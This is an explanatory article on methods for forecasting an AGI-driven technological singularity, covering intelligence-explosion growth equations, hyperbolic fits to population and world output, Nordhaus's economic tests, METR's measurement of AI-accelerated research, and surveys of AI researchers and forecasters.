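# Estimating the likelihood and path of a technological singularity driven by artificial general intelligence

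## What a forecast of a singularity has to estimate

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI systems beyond human level drive technological progress at a rapidly rising pace. For decades, the people who wrote about it were mostly essayists and science-fiction writers. By 2026, people at the companies that build AI were writing about it too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It is still unclear whether research can estimate when AI beyond human level will arrive and what would follow, or whether the published dates and probabilities are guesswork. Part of the difficulty is that people who forecast "the singularity" often forecast different things.

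### What the word covers

The central argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument implies that machines would keep improving, but it doesn't establish how fast. To forecast that, one has to estimate how much better each machine would be than the last and how long each would take to build.

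Good predicted that, more probably than not, someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He described his conclusions as primarily opinions. He also thought it fairly probable that, once a machine of ordinary human ability was possible, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, but he gave no data for the factor of two. In the paper's discussion of memory, he named the probabilities of events that have never occurred as one of the main difficulties of his subject.

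The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which is a claim about prediction as much as about machines. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, largely because computer hardware was improving steadily. His forecast covered four routes to such intelligence, namely AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

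Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings writers have given the term. Four concern speed: accelerating change, technology that speeds up the development of further technology, progress that becomes infinite in finite time (which few if any writers believe), and the point on an S-shaped curve when growth begins to slow. Two concern minds: Good's intelligence explosion and the mere appearance of superintelligence. The other three are a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, a shift to a new form of social organisation, and a crisis caused by growing complexity. A person can accept some of these and reject others. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, he described one long exponential without a decisive tipping point. That description fits accelerating change but leaves open the question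 of Good's intelligence explosion.

Related terms are defined just as loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI; Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes machines with general intellectual capabilities "far outstripping those of humans". Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems help design better AI systems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) links the terms causally, with recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the end state.

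Whether a forecast treats recursive self-improvement as already under way can depend on how the term is defined. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), reserves it for AI that designs its own successor with no human involvement. By that standard it had not begun at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in the autumn of 2026, because human researchers still ran the work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it more widely, to include cases where AI only multiplies the speed of progress or where the gains soon fade. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise writes that some version of the self-improvement loop already operates. A survey that asked for the date of "recursive self-improvement" without defining it would average answers based on both definitions.

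### Four quantities and the conditions between them

Even with the terms defined, a forecast can address any of four questions: whether AGI will arrive at all, when it will arrive, whether AI progress will then accelerate, and how far that progress will go before something stops it. Good's forecast combined the first three in one sentence. Vinge gave a date for AGI's arrival and expected the rest to follow soon after.

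The distinction matters because many of the published probabilities are conditional. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives about a 50% chance that progress in AI software would keep accelerating once AI did all the work of improving it. The paper gives no probability that AI will come to do all that work. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that it will by 2040. The unconditional probability of automation by 2040 followed by acceleration is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. A second forecaster who accepts the same 50% but gives automation by 2040 only a 10% chance arrives at 5%. Their results differ sixfold even though they agree on the chance of acceleration after automation. Even the 30% is too high, because the paper's 50% sets aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, and the paper notes that the probability must be lower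 once these are included.

### The growth equation

Whether progress accelerates is the part of the problem that mathematics can state most sharply. Let A stand for the capability of AI systems, or the efficiency of their software, and suppose that the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached:

dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, c is a constant that sets the overall pace, and ε (epsilon) determines the shape of the curve. In models of research, ε = λ − β, where λ is the returns to research effort and β measures how strongly past progress makes new ideas harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, c·A^ε. Each time A doubles, this rate is multiplied by 2^ε, so each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before.

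| ε | Type of growth | Doubling times in months, if the first takes 12 | All doublings added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than exponential (a straight line) | 12, 24, 48, 96, … | No limit |
| 0 | Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12, … | No limit |
| 1 | Hyperbolic | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … | 24 months |

With ε = 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into two years. The solution reaches infinity at a definite date, a property mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The same happens for every ε above 0. If the first doubling still takes 12 months, the singularity comes after more than 24 months when ε is below 1 and after less than 24 months when ε is above 1. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world by that date.

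The economists Hakenes and Irmen, whose work Sandberg reviews, drew a stronger conclusion. They required a plausible law of knowledge growth to hold over all time, past and future, so they accepted only ε = 0. Sandberg objects that a highly simplified model need not hold forever. Theories of gravity also contain mathematical singularities, and physicists take them as signs of where the theory stops applying. Sandberg's argument is the stronger one, because a hyperbola may fit well for a long period and fail only near the end, and the forecaster is interested in the period before it fails.

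Growth can also be faster than exponential without any finite-time singularity. Sandberg reports two variants that the roboticist Hans Moravec explored. If A grows at the rate (1 + log A)·A, the result is a double exponential, which is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, A reaches infinity at a finite time. Since such a small change in an assumed formula can determine whether a singularity occurs, a singularity date derived from the algebra alone should be treated with caution.

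A small ε is also hard to estimate in practice. With ε = 0.1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next four doublings take 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 and 9.1 months. With ε = −0.1, they take 12.9, 13.8, 14.8 and 15.8 months. Noise in a measure of AI capability could easily hide a one-month difference between successive doublings. Yet growth with ε = 0.1 reaches a finite-time singularity after about fifteen years, while growth with ε = −0.1 never reaches one. If ε is 0.2, the singularity comes in less than eight years.

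### Three loops

The equation contains no ceiling, and it leaves out the generation time, the time that one round of improvement takes. Both depend on what the AI is improving. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, synthetic training data and ways of using computing power at run time. Training a new leading model takes about three months.
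- In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Factories must then adopt the new technology and print a stock of chips, which takes many months.
- In the chip-production loop, robots build and run more chip factories. A new factory takes years.

They expect AI to take over the loops in that order, since software work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows. They put the odds of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. By their estimates, then, a software-only explosion would be the fastest kind but also the least likely to sustain itself. Even if a loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, progress jumps in pace when AI first takes over the work, then slows again.

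A forecast also has to estimate how far each loop could run. Davidson and colleagues measure this in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. They estimate that software could add about 13 orders of magnitude, chip technology 6 and chip production 5, with another 9 if industry captured all the sun's energy from space. Thirteen orders of magnitude is about 43 doublings, which would take 43 years at a constant 12 months each. In the hyperbolic row of the table, almost all of them happen within two years. An explosion can therefore be very large without growth ever becoming infinite, and Muehlhauser (2012) requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

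### Measured, estimated and judged inputs

The 50% and the 13 orders of magnitude are different kinds of input from a benchmark score, which is measured. A forecaster reads a measured input from records or tests. An estimated input is inferred from measurements using a model, so it depends on the model's assumptions. A judged input rests on someone's opinion, which may be well informed.

All three kinds appear in a report on Anthropic that the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's benchmark index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is a measurement, although METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration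 to the use of AI, which is an estimate because nobody can observe the same company over the same year without AI. In informal polls, staff judged themselves up to 12 times as productive as they would otherwise be, but METR considered this judgement very weak evidence. Tadepalli points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure how far AI has automated AI research, a problem that affects all such figures.

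A forecast can depend more on one input that has to be estimated by judgment than on all the inputs that can be measured. Sandberg describes a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. It starts when machines reach roughly human problem-solving ability. Money then buys computing power, which adds artificial members to the research community, and the larger community makes computing power cheaper at a faster rate. The price initially halves every four years, a rate that can be checked against price records, but future spending on AI has to be estimated by judgment. If spending adds the equivalent of the whole human research community in the first year, the model reaches its singularity in between four and five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth a little over twenty-one.

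### How to check a forecast

The simplest way to check a forecast is to wait. The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, so Good's prediction failed. But he had called it only "more probable than not", which allows for being wrong almost half the time, so one miss cannot show that his odds were bad. Vinge's window, which he repeated unchanged in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), is open until 2030. He had also written in 1993 that if his forecast was wrong, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. Such a statement is more useful than the date because observers can test it sooner.

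Forecasts of intermediate quantities can be checked even sooner. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* compares AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for 2026, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, with METR's figure of about 2. The forecast looks too low, but METR's range of about 1.3 to 3 starts roughly where Greenblatt's ends, and the test covers only one company.

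A second check is out-of-sample fit, in which the forecaster fits a curve to the data up to some date and compares it with later data. Close agreement with the data used for the fit proves little. Sandberg cites a formula by Gerald Hawkins for the dates of fundamental shifts in human thought, which converges on the year 2053 and rests on five data points. Theodore Modis found that a list of evolutionary turning points followed an S-curve with the present near its midpoint, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same list and found a rate of change that doubles every decade. Only events after the list ends could show which was right. Sandberg warns that people remember recent events better and pick milestones that suit their expectations.

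The last check is whether different methods agree, which counts only as far as they draw on different inputs. In 1992 most participants at a workshop on machine intelligence accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A year later, Vinge gave a window of 2005 to 2030. The two ranges are close, but they share an extrapolation, because Vinge cited Moravec for the hardware trend. Records of population or economic output over centuries would be a more independent source. Sandberg doubts that they can provide this check, because fitting them presupposes that the singularity grows out of a large-scale process already under way. He thinks such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion.

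## Extrapolating the long-run growth of population and output

The oldest quantitative way to predict the date of a singularity is to take figures for the size of the human population or economy over many centuries, fit a curve in which the growth rate rises with size, and find the date at which the curve goes to infinity. This method does not require a theory of AI.

### The hyperbola that ended in 2026

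In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published such a date in the journal *Science*: Friday, 13 November 2026. They used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after dropping those that seemed to be copies of others. In most species, they reasoned, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. They made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is population. This is the growth equation of the previous section with N in place of A and ε = 1/k. A least-squares fit gave k = 0.990, so ε is about 1.01, and the formula is

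N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The growth rate in any year equals 0.99 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling uses up about half of the remaining time. The fitted curve typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%. The table sets its later values beside rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
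|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% a year |

The real population was above the curve for more than thirty years. Umpleby's 1987 check in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms reports the same for 1994 in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The curve then overtook the population, and by 2020 it was more than three times too high. It gives 205 billion people for the start of 2026. In October of that year, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the predicted date was a month away and the population was still finite. A little over 8 billion people were alive on November 13.

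The hyperbola's failure was visible in the growth rate much sooner than in the total population. According to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The formula predicted only 1.7% for 1968, which is how the population stayed above its predictions. From about 1980 the formula predicted more than 2.1%, a rate the population never reached again. Anyone comparing growth rates could have rejected the hyperbola by then, seven years before Umpleby's note reported that the total was still above the prediction.

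Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology raised the value of schooling, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

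The date was also less certain than a named Friday suggests. It had an error of 5.5 years, which assumes that the form fitted in 1960 is right, and Roodman takes the Friday the 13th as a joke. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online article with an adjustable version of the curve, gets a reasonable fit with k = 1.17 and infinity around 2100, so *Science*'s readers could have obtained a quite different date. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that early growth looked exponential and that the hyperbola held only from about 1700, with a singularity in 2030.

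Von Foerster's team offered a kind of out-of-sample check. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these errors are measured from the team's own predicted date, and the successive estimates were converging on an event that did not happen.

### Why a larger population grew faster

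A curve fit alone gives no reason to expect the pattern to continue, but Roodman describes a mechanism that the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993. For most of history people lived near subsistence, so better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone can use an idea once one person has it.

In the simplest version, population P is proportional to the level of technology T. If each person contributes equally to invention, technology grows at the rate gP, where g is a constant. Population must grow at the same rate, so dP/dt = gP². This is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1, almost exactly the 1960 value. Kremer fitted a more general version to population data from a million years ago to 1960 and estimated ε at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

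Whether a model predicts a singularity still depends a good deal on the form of its equations. Kremer adapted his model from one by the demographer Ronald Lee, and both describe much the same feedback between population and technology. Lee's equations produce double-exponential growth, whereas Kremer's reformulation restored the finite-time singularity.

In Kremer's mechanism, extra output leads to a larger population. That link broke down in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. New ideas kept raising output, but the extra output no longer increased the number of inventors as it had before. Population had become a poor measure of the process Kremer described, and later work mostly used economic output instead.

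### Hanson's growth modes

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson fitted a different curve to two million years of world output, a sum of exponentials with different doubling times. The fastest-growing term can be too small to notice for a very long time before it dominates the total. Hanson's terms correspond to the toolmaking, agricultural and industrial eras. He projected another growth mode from the pattern of the earlier changes, in which, by Roodman's account, output would double in a matter of days.

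Hyperbolic growth should speed up continuously, so decades of steady growth are evidence against it. In Hanson's model, however, steady growth is normal between transitions and gives no warning of the next one, so the model is hard to refute with recent data. The model's forecast of a new growth mode also rests on three eras and the two transitions between them, which is very little data for estimating a pattern.

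The early figures are poor as well. Hanson regarded the usual population numbers for the time before 10,000 BCE as forty-year-old speculation and replaced them with more recent ones. Roodman looked into one of the replacements, a 1984 estimate of half a million people, and found that its stated area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. He wrote to the scientist responsible, who readily assumed that he had made a mistake.

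### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to give the hyperbola a statistical basis. His preferred data on world output run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Output starts at $1.6 billion, based on an estimated 4 million people and an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion. The economic historian Angus Maddison had estimated income per person for the years 1 and 1000 and for dates from 1500 on. For other dates before 1500, Roodman assumed that income rose in step with population. Only the recent figures are close to being measurements. He used published error margins of 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700 and 100% for 10,000 BCE, and gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

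In outline, his model sets

growth rate of output = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world output, s is a constant, δ is a small term for depreciation, and B plays the part of ε. Shocks arrive continuously and carry forward, since a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Roodman chose the parameters that made each observation most probable given the one before it. He then ran the fitted model thousands of times to generate alternative histories. Some economies that start in 10,000 BCE explode by 3000 BCE, and others have still not done so by 5000 CE.

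Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. In simulations starting from actual 2019 output, the median path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The fitted model puts the chance of no explosion at about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion merely possible. Neither the date nor the probability allows for the possibility that the equation is wrong, and the date varies considerably with the data used.

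| Data | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same series, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Output as estimated by Brad De Long, stopped in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

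The first two rows damage the forecast most. Adding nineteen more years of data moved the predicted date sixteen years later, so the explosion came only three years closer in that time. De Long's series gives a date that has already passed. Errors in the ancient figures matter much less. When Roodman scaled those figures up or down by their full margins, the median moved only to 2043 or 2050.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each observation and finding that observation's percentile among the simulated outcomes. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out above the 90th percentile, and all four values since 1990 came out low. The model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution, then predicted further acceleration that did not happen. A rough calculation, ignoring shocks and depreciation,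 puts growth on the curve at 1 divided by the product of B and the years remaining, or about 6.5% a year for 2019. The real economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year. Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year or more by 2043.

The model has a different problem with the million-year series. It gives a 97.8% chance that the human economy would never have taken off. Either people were extremely lucky or, as Roodman acknowledges, the model leaves out a lot.

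Roodman still thinks economists are too quick to assume steady growth. In standard growth models, growth is constant only if the modeller includes an input that already grows at a constant rate. If output affects every input, the economy usually shrinks or explodes. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, but population growth there, a natural candidate for the constant input, fell from 2.9% to 0.7% over the same two centuries. Economists have no simple theory for why income growth stayed so even, so it is hard to be sure it will continue. This is a fair argument against confidence in 2.5% growth for the rest of the century, but it is not evidence for an explosion in 2047. Instability can also end in collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy began to explode and then fell to zero.

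### Kurzweil's 2045 and the choice of milestones

Ray Kurzweil extrapolated technological progress rather than population or output. His law of accelerating returns holds that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so the pace of progress itself grows exponentially. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted the singularity for 2045, because he calculated that by then the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He chose that threshold himself, and his curve is still finite in 2045.

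The evidence that computing has become cheaper is solid. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Using this trend to predict the date of machine intelligence also requires an estimate of how much computing power matches a brain. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, cites estimates from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it takes about five years to grow tenfold, so the choice of estimate can move the predicted date by as much as 57 years.

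Kurzweil's other evidence is a chart of milestones in evolution and history that arrive at ever shorter intervals. The choice of milestones can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose someone knows recent history better and so lists events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years ago. The gaps between events halve each time, and the dates converge on the present. Someone making a list the same way in 1500 would have found the dates converging on 1500.

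Other lists of milestones give different dates. Roodman mentions François Meyer, who in 1947 saw upswings in human development at 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. Each gap is about 0.4 times the one before, so if the pattern continues the dates converge around 2200. Milestones enter the data only because someone selected them, whereas output and population figures are at least attempts to measure something that existed whether or not a historian thought it important.

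### Looking for a singularity in economic data

Nordhaus instead asked what the economy would look like if it were approaching a singularity, then checked whether it looks like that. He first circulated the work in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2021. He defines a singularity as a point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. Whether that can happen depends on how easily information can replace everything else, such as labour, energy and materials. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, buyers respond to cheaper information by buying so much more of it that its share of total spending rises. If it is below 1, the share falls, and whatever is still scarce eventually limits growth.

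He first looked at consumers, comparing changes in price with changes in expenditure across 89 categories of American spending since 1929. Categories that became relatively cheaper tended to take a smaller share of spending, so substitution was weak. Even strong substitution by consumers would have raised growth only towards the rate of the fastest-improving sector. Growth without limit requires firms to be able to substitute information for labour in production.

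*Failed Singularity Model* describes one simulation in which labour is constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes, because capital gradually takes over the work. With that elasticity, a 1% rise in effective capital per worker increases the ratio of capital's income to labour's by 0.2%. Technical change alone would take about 35 years to raise capital's share of income from a third to a half. A singularity of this kind would approach slowly enough to be detected in ordinary statistics.

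Nordhaus derived several signs that would indicate an approaching singularity. *Failed Singularity Model* counts six and reports that the data contradicted four, while Futurism counts seven and reports that two were met. The two signs that were consistent with one were a rising share of income going to capital and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock, but both were changing slowly. Productivity growth should have been speeding up but was not. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

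The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since turned the tests into a running tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated in July 2026. It has twelve indicators, including three of the six original tests and new ones such as interest rates and electricity generation.

| What Nordhaus looked for | Stanford's treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Dropped: hard to measure promptly |
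| Productivity growth rises | No sign of a break |
| Capital's share of income rises | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises relative to output | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information capital's share rises | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Productivity gains missing from official accounts rise | Dropped: hard to measure |

Six of the twelve indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The lab found nothing decisive. Interest rates moved from neutral in an earlier edition to mild by July. The two strong ratings need some care because the lab compares each series with a range simulated around its fitted 2010 level, so a trend that simply continues can be rated strong. Both capital's share of income and the share of software and research in fixed assets were continuing long upward trends. Growth in output and productivity, which a singularity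 is supposed to change, looked ordinary.

The lab's reason for dropping the fourth test also weakens one of Nordhaus's negative results. If machines become productive enough, each unit of capital yields more output, so the ratio of capital to output could fall on the way to a singularity. An acceleration confined to research inside AI companies would also have little effect on any of these statistics until its products had spread through the economy.

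### Could AI restart the acceleration?

The long-run record shows that economic growth has sped up by a very large factor before. A forecaster who treats growth of 3% a year as fixed ignores most of history. A plausible mechanism for the speedup is that output supports more inventors, who in turn raise output. AI could in principle repair the broken link from output to more inventors, because a company can spend its income on more computers to run AI researchers, whatever happens to birth rates. Li and colleagues apply the same growth law to software on that basis.

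We cannot infer from past growth whether the repaired loop would be strong enough, because all twelve thousand years of output data come from the period in which people did the inventing. In Kendiukhov's model, AI improves exponentially while human engineers do the work, then hyperbolically once it matches them and designs its own successors. He points out that current growth fits any assumed relation between an engineer's intelligence and the rate of progress, as long as one adjusts a constant. Under one such relation, the model reaches infinity about two years after AI matches people, and under another it never does.

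## Surveys of experts and forecasters

AI researchers and practised forecasters may know things that growth curves don't capture. Several organisations have asked them for dates and probabilities. Their answers are judgments, but we can still test their reliability by checking whether they stay similar when someone rewords the question and whether they turn out to be right over time.

### The AI Impacts surveys

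The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the team contacted everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues, around 20,000 people, and paid respondents about $50. About 15% replied, or 2,778 people. According to the project's *FAQ*, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they took part.

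The latest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024, but its results came out 21 months later, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate biases a survey's results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected this, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts partly checked for such bias by looking up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia replied at only 84% of the average rate, and those who did reply expected human-level AI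 earlier than others. Correcting for this would make the forecast date earlier. In 2024 researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented too, since their employers now publish less at the venues the team draws names from. They are the most likely to have seen unreleased models, though they also have a stake in those models' success.

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asked respondents to consider what is feasible, even if nobody adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. It also asked them to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. This standard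 is more demanding than the one in an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, which required only a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

Each respondent gives either probabilities for three fixed years or years for three fixed probabilities. AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution, a curve with a long tail to the right, to each person's three points and combines all the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance of HLMI by 2040 and another gives 99%. The plain average is about 60%. An analyst could instead convert each probability to odds (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and take the geometric mean, which corresponds to a probability of 83%.

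For 2023 the combined curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The second date is the one that news reports usually quote.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also put the question in terms of jobs, asking when every occupation would become fully automatable. The combined forecasts for the two versions reached 50% at very different dates.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
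|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people should be no later than the date when they can do every task better and more cheaply. Differences between the respondents probably don't explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigns most questions at random. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large and think that differences in definition and phrasing may contribute. Perhaps respondents think of a benchmark problem when they read "task", but of a surgeon or a plumber, and everything that could delay replacing them, when they read "occupation".

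Whatever the cause, researchers do not seem to have a settled date in mind. The 56-year gap in 2024 is almost three times the 19 years by which the HLMI date has moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042. Someone who quotes 2042 as "what AI researchers expect" could have quoted 2098 from the same survey.

The direction of change is more reliable than the dates themselves. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, in response to almost identical questions. Part of the drop between 2022 and 2023 might come from AI Impacts inviting researchers from six venues instead of two. But ChatGPT also appeared between the two surveys and probably changed some researchers' minds.

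The wording of a question affects probabilities as well as dates. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who told people about some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to give the risk of human extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than under the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that it is unclear which wording produces better answers. That is fair, but the small probabilities in surveys of this kind are still weak evidence.

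### What respondents expect after human-level AI

The survey question closest to asking about a singularity concerns what would happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives, rather than when it arrives. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Respondents were split on whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

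Most of these researchers expected a great acceleration, but thought it would probably take longer than two years to arrive. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a similar result from a survey of experts in 2012 and 2013, who expected superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI. Thirty years is long enough for either a sudden explosion or a slow transformation of the economy, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of which one respondents had in mind.

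Both results are also conditional on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) being built. A 2016 respondent who gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and dramatic acceleration a 20% chance of following within two years, would put the chance of both at about 10%. The 2016 respondents answered before anyone had built a large language model, so their opinions about how AI might improve AI had little evidence behind them.

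Opinion has spread since, and researchers in a newer poll disagreed even about whether recursive self-improvement already existed. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. The poll defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human intervention. Of the respondents, 26.2% said this already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years, and 2.9% thought it would never happen. While 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 52.4% thought that reaching it would require a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way on the 26.2%, and nothing suggests that the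 sample was random.

### Standing panels and open forecasting

AI Impacts surveys researchers, who may know a lot about AI but little about forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to cover both skills with a panel that includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced this panel, which answers a new survey every month.

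The institute asked the panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, defining it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median panellist put the chance of that at 80%. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens after 2050.

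Metaculus, a forecasting website, pools predictions from anyone who registers. As of 26 July 2026, the median predicted date was 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

| Who answered | When | Event | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
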